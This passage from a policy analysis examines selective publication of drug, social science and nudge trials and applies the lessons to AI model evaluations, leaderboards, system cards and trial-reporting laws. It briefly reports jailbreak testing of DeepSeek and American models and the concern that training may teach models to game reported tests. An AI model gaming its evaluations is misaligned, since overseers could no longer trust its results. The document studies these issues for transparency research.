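The other two misreported trials, both of desvenlafaxine, had each failed on their main outcome. The researchers combined them in one article, worded the findings favourably, and changed the planned method of allowing for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was significant, but Turner and colleagues calculated that it would not have been without the change of method. The article presented this result in the abstract and at the start of the results section, and reported the two original failures only from the fifth page of that section.

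Reporting seems to have improved, but the smaller exaggeration is weak evidence of it. The newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, and larger trials reduce the exaggeration even if journals are just as selective. The gap also disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA chooses those doses because they did well in trials, so that analysis leaves out many of the failures. The rise in accurate reporting of unfavourable trials, from 11% to 47%, is better evidence, though it comes from only four drugs.

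Researchers without a regulator's files have had to look for missing trials themselves. In 2010 Eyding and colleagues recovered unpublished data on another antidepressant, reboxetine, and found that the published trials had made it look better and safer than it was. Finding the paroxetine trials was easier because the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had to post the results of every trial it sponsored. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could therefore use a complete set, including the anxiety trials that earlier reviews based on the FDA's files had left out.

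### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Drug companies have an obvious reason to hide failed trials, but social scientists, who usually have nothing to sell, also filter their results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 experiments from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose experiments that fit inside a survey, such as asking the same question in two wordings. Reviewers choose the best proposals, and a survey company runs them on representative samples of Americans.

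Every experiment had passed the same review and had enough participants, so poor quality was an unlikely reason for one to go unpublished. The programme also archived all its experiments. Franco and her colleagues searched for papers on each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if it supported few or none. The counts come from a presentation of the study.

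| Result | No paper | Unpublished paper | Published paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

Journals published 62% of the experiments with strong results and 21% of those with null results. Most of the difference arose because the researchers never wrote a paper on 31 of the 48 null results. Journals published similar shares of the papers that were written, 10 of 17 with null results and 56 of 87 with strong results. This doesn't prove that editors were impartial, because 17 papers are too few to detect a moderate bias, and researchers may have written up only their most interesting null results.

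Leading journals do publish null results, at least from some fields. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials that four leading medical journals had published since 2010. In 25 of them, the main result was not significant.

In the survey programme, 26 researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had published papers supporting their original idea using smaller, less representative samples.

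None of these explanations involves a sponsor or an official blocking a paper, so removing a veto would not have made these results public. An AI evaluation could go unpublished in the same way if the law only permitted the evaluator to publish it.

Franco and colleagues also compared the questionnaires from a group of political science experiments with the published articles. On average, the experimenters had measured 8.7 outcomes and reported 5.5. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, since articles have limited space, but readers couldn't tell how many results the experimenters had chosen from.

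The study's main weakness is that it relied on researchers' own descriptions of their results, because their original proposals were not public. Franco and her colleagues found that even large errors in these descriptions would not have changed their conclusion. They also argued that selective publication was probably at least as bad elsewhere, since these researchers had competed for their place in the programme and had more reason than most to publish.

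### A complete government record

The closest parallel to a government that publishes all its evaluations comes from "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how public bodies deal with people, such as a clearer letter or a reminder to pay a fine. A nudge doesn't remove any options or significantly change what they cost.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial from two American units: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. Between 2015 and July 2019, the units ran 165 trials on almost 37 million people and kept a report on each one, whatever it found. The federal unit also put its results online. Only 13% of the trials had become academic papers.

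The two economists selected 126 government trials that measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated, and compared people who received a nudge with a control group. They applied the same criteria to academic journal trials, using two earlier reviews, and found 26. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. A city sending 10,000 reminders might therefore expect 870 more people to respond based on the journal trials, but only 140 more based on the government trials.

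The academic results showed signs of filtering. DellaVigna and Linos measured how far the best result in each trial was from the cut-off for significance. Of the academic trials within one standard error of the cut-off, nine cleared it and only two missed it. Without a filter, there would be no reason for such a sharp drop just below the cut-off. The smaller academic trials also reported larger effects, as in the worked example, where small studies reach significance only if they overestimate the effect. The government trials showed neither pattern.

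The economists estimated from these patterns that an academic trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. They calculated that if all the academic trials had been published, the average effect would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7. Selective publication therefore accounted for 4.8 of the 7.3 points between the two records, or about two-thirds.

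After allowing for differences between the nudges, the economists attributed about three-quarters of the gap to selective publication and about a fifth to those differences. One difference was that academics delivered 28% of their nudges in person, which seemed to work better than writing to people, while the government units delivered less than 1% that way.

These shares are uncertain because they rest on only 26 academic trials. The estimate of two-thirds has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so selective publication could plausibly explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it. In an earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that it could explain the whole gap. Some of the published nudges may also have been better ideas, and the economists could not tell how much of their success was due to luck.

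They also simulated what would have happened to the government trials under other conditions. The table shows the average effect readers would have seen, in percentage points.

| Size of trials | Complete publication | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|
| As in the nudge units (typically about 10,000 people per nudge) | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| As in the academic journals (typically about 480 people per nudge) | 1.39 | 3.35 |

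Selective publication exaggerated the average effect, most with small trials but also with large ones. When all trials were published, small trials did not bias the average.

The 16 real government trials that became papers were a partial exception. DellaVigna and Linos describe them in *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022). Significant results were again much more likely to become papers, but the average effect in those papers was 0.97 points, slightly below the 1.39 points for all the trials. Their explanation is that these trials were large and their results didn't vary much, so selection had less effect on the average. Incomplete publication can therefore leave the average roughly right, but readers needed the complete record to know that it had in this case.

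The economists also asked people to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median guess was 4 points among 66 academics, almost three times the true figure, and 1.95 among 28 nudge practitioners. The published literature may not be the only reason the academics were further off, because the practitioners had generally run more trials and neither group was a random sample. But the guesses suggest that people inside these programmes knew more about the size of the effects than most outside experts did.

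The federal unit put every result online, but this had not corrected the academics' expectations. Separate reports may do little for outsiders until somebody combines them, as DellaVigna and Linos did. For three of the nudges, the reports also gave no effect size, only that the result was not significant. The economists could read two of the missing effects off a graph and had to count the third as zero.

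The units reported on every trial, and their leaders estimated that analysis and writing took two months per trial on average, compared with almost eight for the academics, who had to write a journal article.

The full record has made governments' enthusiasm for nudges harder to justify. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites it among the reasons for growing doubt that they can achieve much. DellaVigna and Linos were more positive, because an extra 1.4 percentage points is an 8% improvement on the usual response and a better letter costs almost no more to send than a bad one.

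### Heart trials before and after registration

The usual remedy for selective publication is a public registry where researchers must list each trial and its main outcome in advance. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would require registration before a trial began. A 2007 law required registration for many American trials, although not everyone has complied.

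In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two did. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

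Unpublished trials are an unlikely explanation, because an earlier review had found that 97% of the institute's trials of this size were published. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that researchers in the earlier trials had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than their main outcome. If the researchers could have presented one of those benefits as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

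The two researchers also checked other explanations. Comparing new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos might have made the later trials a harder test, but about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods. Drug company funding was common after 2000, but that should have produced more favourable results.

As Kaplan and Irvin acknowledged, their before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. Other things changed at the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute became more involved in designing its trials, and journals asked for fuller reports. Every trial in the sample after 2000 was registered and none before 2000 was, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from the effect of the date.

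Their list of trials gives two further reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened. Registration could have committed the researchers to a main outcome before the results came in, but it can't have influenced the original design of those trials. The later trials also measured different outcomes. About half of the earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often change more easily than the risk of death, compared with only four of the later trials. This difference can't explain the whole decline, though, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the number finding a benefit fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

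Most very large trials find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit in 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%. Compared with that, Kaplan and Irvin's figure of 57% for trials before 2000 looks unusually high, and their 8% for later trials looks unusually low.

The evidence that antidepressant reporting improved also comes from a before-and-after comparison. Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had probably played a major part, but noted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them.

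A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period, and the 30 newer antidepressant trials allow a rough version. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of them, and all 22 appeared in journals. Of the eight without a number, six never appeared. This fits the idea that registration makes trials harder to hide, but five of those six tested vilazodone, so one drug's history could account for most of the difference. Both failed desvenlafaxine trials had registry numbers, but the researchers still changed the analysis and put the better result first.

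## What selective disclosure does to knowledge about AI models

Turner and colleagues could measure the bias in antidepressant research because the FDA had a complete set of trials to compare with those published in journals. Nobody outside government can do the same for official AI evaluations, since no state evaluator has released all its results. The closest substitute is a public ranking of chatbots on which companies could test models privately and choose which scores to publish.

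### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site calculates a score for each model from many such "battles", giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To look for unannounced models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Developers did not have to publish any of these versions' scores. The paper's conference version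 reports that one developer tested 27 versions and then made only one public, which ranked second.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every score was measured honestly. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true level, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. The best score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high. For the best of 27 versions, the average excess is about two standard errors.

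Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the organisers that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error in the first test imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average.

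Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. LMArena, which operates the site, also disputed their findings. It pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

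LMArena had a better objection about the size of the effect. The researchers had also simulated it, and their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately.

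If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When quality and chance contribute equally to the spread of scores, half of the lead comes from quality, and users get a better model. Selective publication of the antidepressant trials had no such benefit, because the company sold the same drug whichever trials it published. But Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

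The leaderboard's constant supply of new votes gives it a protection that government reports lack. If a state evaluator tests a model once and gets a lucky result, that result stays in the report. An access agreement could create the same problem as the leaderboard if a developer submitted several versions and agreed to publication for only one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which evaluators state whether they also tested earlier versions and left out the results. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. LMArena planned the milder step of marking a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, and only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

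### Outside tests in developers' own reports

People learn about many outside tests from the developer's system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and some outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped test.

Model cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Even the fuller reports are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three of the most detailed from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that each gave useful details about its chemical and biological tests that the other two left out.

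Developers disclose even less about AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, in an index of 30 leading agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published data from outside testing. Only four had their own system card.

Government findings also reach the public through developers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that the card included results from AISI's independent testing. Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with others and whether its training data included test answers. But some headline results depended on internal tests or settings that outsiders could not use.

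Thin reporting makes selective reporting hard to detect, but it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results, since a system card covers many subjects and a company may think few readers want the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded one arrangement in which outside evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings, and readers get only that summary if the evaluators don't publish.

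### How companies respond to published findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gives some reason to doubt that public findings push developers into fixing problems, as supporters of a publication duty might expect. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

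Casper and his colleagues found no adequate public response from the company for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. They counted a response as adequate only if the company announced a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

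The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because it includes any company that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The study also covers only published findings, which could bias the figure in either direction. Companies will look less responsive than they are if evaluators tend to keep a finding private when the developer fixes it promptly, and more responsive if evaluators withhold the findings that companies most want to ignore. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day of CAISI's private warning, but nobody can calculate how typical that was without the unpublished reports.

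The study weakens the argument that publication by itself makes models safer. It is less relevant to the argument that customers and insurers need findings for their own decisions, because they can act on a report even if the developer ignores it. A law could also require developers to respond to serious findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and how, explain why they reject any important ones, and report on their progress.

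### Thirty missing results

Suppose a state evaluator has tested 40 models and published results for ten of them, two of which are worrying. The share of all 40 models that are worrying could be anywhere from 5% (two in 40), if none of the other 30 is, to 80% (32 in 40), if all of them are. A reader might guess 20% from the published results. The possible range is 75 percentage points wide, the same as the share of results that are missing. For CAISI, which had published about five reports from more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, the range would be almost 90 points wide.

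Readers can get a narrower answer only by making an assumption about how the evaluator chose what to publish. If it picked the ten results at random, the best estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 50%. If it was half as likely to publish a worrying result as a reassuring one, the best estimate rises to 33%. If it was twice as likely to publish a worrying result, perhaps because it wanted to warn people, the estimate falls to 11%. The ten published results are the same in every case, so readers can't use them to work out which assumption is right.

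A bare register would list all 40 models without their results. It would confirm the total and let outsiders see which models to examine, but on its own it would leave the range at 5% to 80%. If other researchers then tested 12 of the 30 models with missing results and found three of them worrying, readers would have 22 results, five of them worrying, and the range would narrow to between 12.5% and 57.5%. This assumes that the researchers could find the same faults without the government's special access, which they often couldn't.

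A register of reviews can also make a developer's silence informative. *Embedded Assessments* describes an arrangement that lets a developer withhold bad findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. If developers published nearly all their good reviews, readers would take an announcement without findings as a bad sign. Developers with middling results would then have a reason to publish too. That reason is weaker if developers often have innocent reasons for withholding findings, and it disappears if nobody announces the review.

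Pooled totals would narrow the range much further. If the evaluator announced that nine of the 40 models were worrying (22.5%), without naming them, readers could work out that seven of the 30 unpublished results were worrying. That is 23%, about the same as among the published ones. If the total were 20, then 18 of the 30 unpublished results would be worrying, or 60%, and readers would know that the published reports were misleading. With either total, readers still wouldn't know which of the 30 models with unpublished results to avoid.

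The evaluator would have to define "worrying" before testing, or it could lower the total by setting a stricter threshold afterwards. It would also have to combine results from enough models, because if it tested only two in a month, the total could easily reveal the result for each.

The capability charts in AISI's trends report track the best model at each point in time. They show, for example, that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Readers can therefore see how quickly the leading models improved, but not how many of the models AISI tested were worrying.

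### Chinese models named, American results private

Since June 2025, CAISI and its successor have published reports only on Chinese models, though they also had plenty of American models to test. By May 2026, every major American developer had agreed to voluntary government tests before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI focused on China as a matter of policy, which it traced to the president's AI Action Plan in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. Choosing models by nationality before testing them doesn't bias the results the way journals biased the antidepressant record, because the choice doesn't depend on what the tests find. CAISI also reported some favorable findings about Chinese models. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and NIST's summary describes it as potentially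 harder to hijack than other Chinese open models.

These reports include some American results for comparison. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Readers can infer that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker against that technique, but not that the American models were safe, because a different technique might have worked better on them.

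The best American models did much better than Kimi K3 in the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran with the American models' safeguards switched off. But someone who sees official warnings only about Chinese models might conclude that those are the most dangerous. Because the report doesn't name the American models, readers can't tell which would be most dangerous if its safeguards failed.

Gaps in the topics covered are harder to interpret. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Khanna wrote in August 2026, citing press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing this kind of finding in its latest evaluations. Readers can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the tests, found nothing of interest or held back the results.

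Other evaluators name American models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2026 evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both done in partnership with the developer, and AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI models the same year. The American government's silence must therefore come from its own choices or the terms of its agreements. It isn't evidence that the private results are bad, since it would be the same if every American model had done well.

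### How AI evaluations differ from drug trials

Doctors combine many trials of a drug to estimate a single effect, and selective publication inflates the estimate. People rarely combine AI evaluations this way. Each one usually describes a particular model, so withholding the report on one model doesn't make the report on another less accurate. This considerably weakens the analogy with medicine, so the antidepressant and nudge results are not good grounds for assuming that published AI results are exaggerated by as much. The main harm is that customers learn nothing about the models whose reports are withheld, so a law would need to make the evaluator publish something about every model it evaluates.

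Studies that compare people working with and without a model's help are an exception. They resemble drug trials so closely that the medical evidence applies to them almost unchanged. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a team that runs three such studies and publishes only the one with a positive result.

AI models also go out of date faster than drugs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI, examines whether a published result for an old model such as GPT-3.5 shows what AI can do now. A drug trial published two years late is still useful if doctors still prescribe the drug, but after two years many AI customers will have moved to a newer model. This weakens the case for publishing old evaluations, except of open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely. It also makes an early deadline more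 important, because a developer might gain almost as much by delaying a report for six months as by blocking it.

Even accurate results may not be comparable if evaluators use different methods. CAISI (2026) estimated from a range of tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, while AISI put the gap at four to seven months using cyber tests. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Researchers haven't settled on a method for evaluating the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was hard to tell whether training had just taught models to do well on the tests that companies report.

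A complete list of scores could therefore still mislead readers, and so could a pooled total that combined tests run with little computing power and tests run with a lot. This weakens the case for publishing scores alone. Readers would also need to know the test plan, the exact model version, how much computing power was used and which safeguards were on.

Finally, a drug company nearly always wants its product to look effective and safe, so doctors can guess that the missing trials were disappointing. An AI developer, by contrast, might want to either suppress or advertise an alarming result. Evidence that a model is unusually good at hacking may worry a regulator but impress a customer, and Anthropic itself published such evidence about Mythos Preview. Evidence that a model's safeguards fail is much less likely to attract customers. Developers would therefore tend to publish too many results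 about impressive abilities and too few about weak safeguards, though this is a prediction based on their incentives rather than a measured pattern.

These mixed incentives weaken the claim that selective disclosure makes AI look safer than it is. The case for a publication duty is still as strong, because readers can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction. In the example of 40 models, that uncertainty alone moved the best estimate from 11% to 33%.

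## Whether laws that require publication are obeyed

Registering a clinical trial makes it harder to hide, but the sponsor can still leave the results off the register. American law has required sponsors to report the results of many trials since 2007, whatever the results show, and a European Union guideline has asked for much the same thing since 2012. These rules are the closest thing to a publication duty that researchers have measured on a large scale. In the first full study of the current American rules, sponsors reported results on time for 41% of trials. Companies did better than universities and government agencies, which is a bad sign for AI evaluations because a government agency would have to publish them.

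### What American law requires

Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices, if the trial has a link to the United States. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are early safety tests, and small feasibility studies of devices. The law did not cover most of the half a million studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

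Each trial has one "responsible party" who must report, normally the sponsor (the company, university or agency that started the trial). The sponsor can pass this duty to the lead researcher only if that person controls the data and has the right to publish the results. An AI law would need a similar condition, because an access agreement could leave a state evaluator with a duty to publish but no right to do so.

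The results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome from the last participant. The responsible party must submit summary tables showing how many people started and finished the trial, the results for each outcome, and what harmful events occurred. The law doesn't require data on individual patients. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs the register and must post the results within 30 days of receiving them.

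A sponsor can get more time if the trial tested a product, or a new use of a product, that the FDA has not yet approved. The results are then due within 30 days of approval. Sponsors can also ask for an extension in exceptional circumstances.

If a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor doesn't correct the violation within 30 days, the FDA can fine it up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. Government agencies that fund trials must also check that a grantee has reported its results before they release more money to it.

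Congress left many details to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which didn't issue its final rule until 2016. The rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. In the ten years between the law and the rule, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered.

### Reporting rates since 2008

Compliance was very poor at first. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and that ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of them within a year and 38.3% by September 2013. Some of these trials were exempt. A check on a sample suggested that 45% of the company-funded trials and 6% of the NIH-funded ones didn't have to report. But even if none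 of the exempt trials had reported, the on-time rate among the rest would have been only about 20%.

The 2016 rule made it much easier to tell which trials the law covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used a September 2019 download of the whole register and found 4,209 trials with results due under the rule. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate had stopped rising in July 2018.

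DeVito and colleagues were cautious about counting trials as late. They left out trials whose due date was unclear and another 666 that had official permission to delay, and they treated results as reported even if NIH was still checking them. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows, so many of the late sponsors were not very late.

The newest official figure is from April 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). This implies that sponsors had reported results for about 70%, which looks like a modest improvement on the 64% of 2019. However, the FDA did not say what period the figure covered, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026).

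Results are still slow to appear, even for successful drugs. Kaplan (2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Since the law allows delays for unapproved drugs, this average doesn't show how many sponsors broke the law.

Companies do seem to report nearly all their trial results eventually if the drug reaches the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines the trials that supported the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Companies had posted results for ten of the 101 trials that predated the law and for all 41 that it covered. They posted 32 of those 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval.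 Among trials with unfavourable results, 17 of the 29 that predated the law had either not been published in a journal or been published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of the six that it covered.

Six trials are very few, and the study doesn't cover drugs that failed to win approval. But it suggests that the same law can work well for one group of trials and badly for another. A company with a drug under review has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, and the approval date is hard to overlook.

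### The European register

The European rule was simpler. Any drug trial conducted in an EU country since 2004 had to be on the EU Clinical Trials Register, and under the 2012 guideline its sponsor had to post results within 12 months of the trial's end. Most phase 1 trials were exempt. The software was delayed, so sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to post overdue results.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that, as of January 2018, 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due had reported them on the register. Goldacre had a stake in the subject because he helped found the AllTrials campaign, but he and his colleagues published their data and code for anyone to check.

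When the researchers searched for a random 100 of the unreported trials, they found results for 46 in journals and five in other documents. So the rate of 49.5% measures how well the rule was obeyed, and understates how much doctors could have learned from a long search. But journal articles are a poor substitute for the register, since they often leave out outcomes and harmful events that are supposed to be reported there.

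Of the 11,531 trials that every participating country had marked as finished in the register, 3,392 had no completion date, so nobody, including the regulators, could tell whether their results were overdue. The researchers had to leave these trials out of their main figure. Of the trials without a date that were otherwise eligible, only 22% had results. If all of these otherwise eligible trials were in fact due to report, the overall reporting rate would fall to about 41%.

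### Companies, universities and governments

In Europe, companies had reported results for 68.1% of the trials whose results were due, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11.0%. Sponsors with many trials on the register had reported a much larger share than those with few, and some large drug companies had reported almost all of theirs.

The American studies found a smaller gap in the same direction. In the 2015 study, companies met the deadline for 17% of their trials, NIH for 8.1%, and other government and academic funders for 5.7%, according to Duke Health. Allowing for the exempt trials would widen the companies' lead. DeVito and colleagues found that by 2019, after adjusting for other differences, the odds that a company reported on time were about three times those for a university or similar sponsor. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4% of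 its trials reported on time, although it sponsored only 194.

NIH runs the register, so it had the most reason to know the law. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined how NIH handled all 72 trials it funded that had results due in 2019 or 2020 (*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial*, 2022). NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and outside researchers with NIH grants ran the other half. The researchers had submitted results on time for 35 trials and late for 12, and had never submitted results for the other 25.

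NIH's own scientists met the requirements in 20 of their 36 trials, and the outside researchers in 15 of theirs. NIH began sending its own scientists reminders about six months before the deadline, but sent outside researchers notices only after they had missed it. The reminders may have helped, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

The auditors blamed weak procedures and limited enforcement. NIH had also kept funding new research by people who had not reported their last trial, although the law required it to check first. NIH accepted the auditors' three recommendations, and the HHS Office of Inspector General lists all of them as implemented by March 2023. The listing records a change in procedure but doesn't show how many researchers have reported since.

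| Source | Trials | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 American trials that ended from January 2008 to August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 7,274 European trials due by January 2018 | Not measured | 49.5% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 American trials due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | 72 NIH-funded trials due in 2019 or 2020 | 48.6% | 65.3% |
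| FDA | American trials, number not given, 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

Universities do worse than drug companies at reporting trial results, although they have no product to protect. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". But two lawyers who advise sponsors said in Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that researchers often don't know about the duty to report, or forget it while they are busy with a journal article. In an earlier survey of American academic organisations, only 35% had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

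The universities' record fits the lawyers' explanation better. Makary's explanation has some support too, because once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

The difference matters for AI because a reminder can help when someone has forgotten to publish, but it won't undo a decision to conceal. Officials reportedly made such a decision in both the June 2026 halt and the shelved NIST exercise. A state evaluator also has far fewer reports to track than a large university has trials, so forgetfulness would seldom be a believable excuse for breaking a publication duty.

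### Notices without fines

Before the FDA fines a sponsor, it sends a letter, called a pre-notice, in which it asks the sponsor to check its records and submit what is missing. If the sponsor doesn't comply, the agency can send a formal notice of noncompliance. It can impose a fine only after sending that notice.

Between 2013 and April 2026, the FDA sent 232 pre-notices but only eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The first formal notice went to the drug company Acceleron in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The second went to Accuitis, the sponsor of a rosacea treatment trial with about 36 participants. Accuitis had ignored a letter from the FDA for nine months, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*.

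The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page has a public table of these cases, with a column for the amount of any fine. As of July 2026, that column was empty. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. If both letters were formal notices, the total is now ten.

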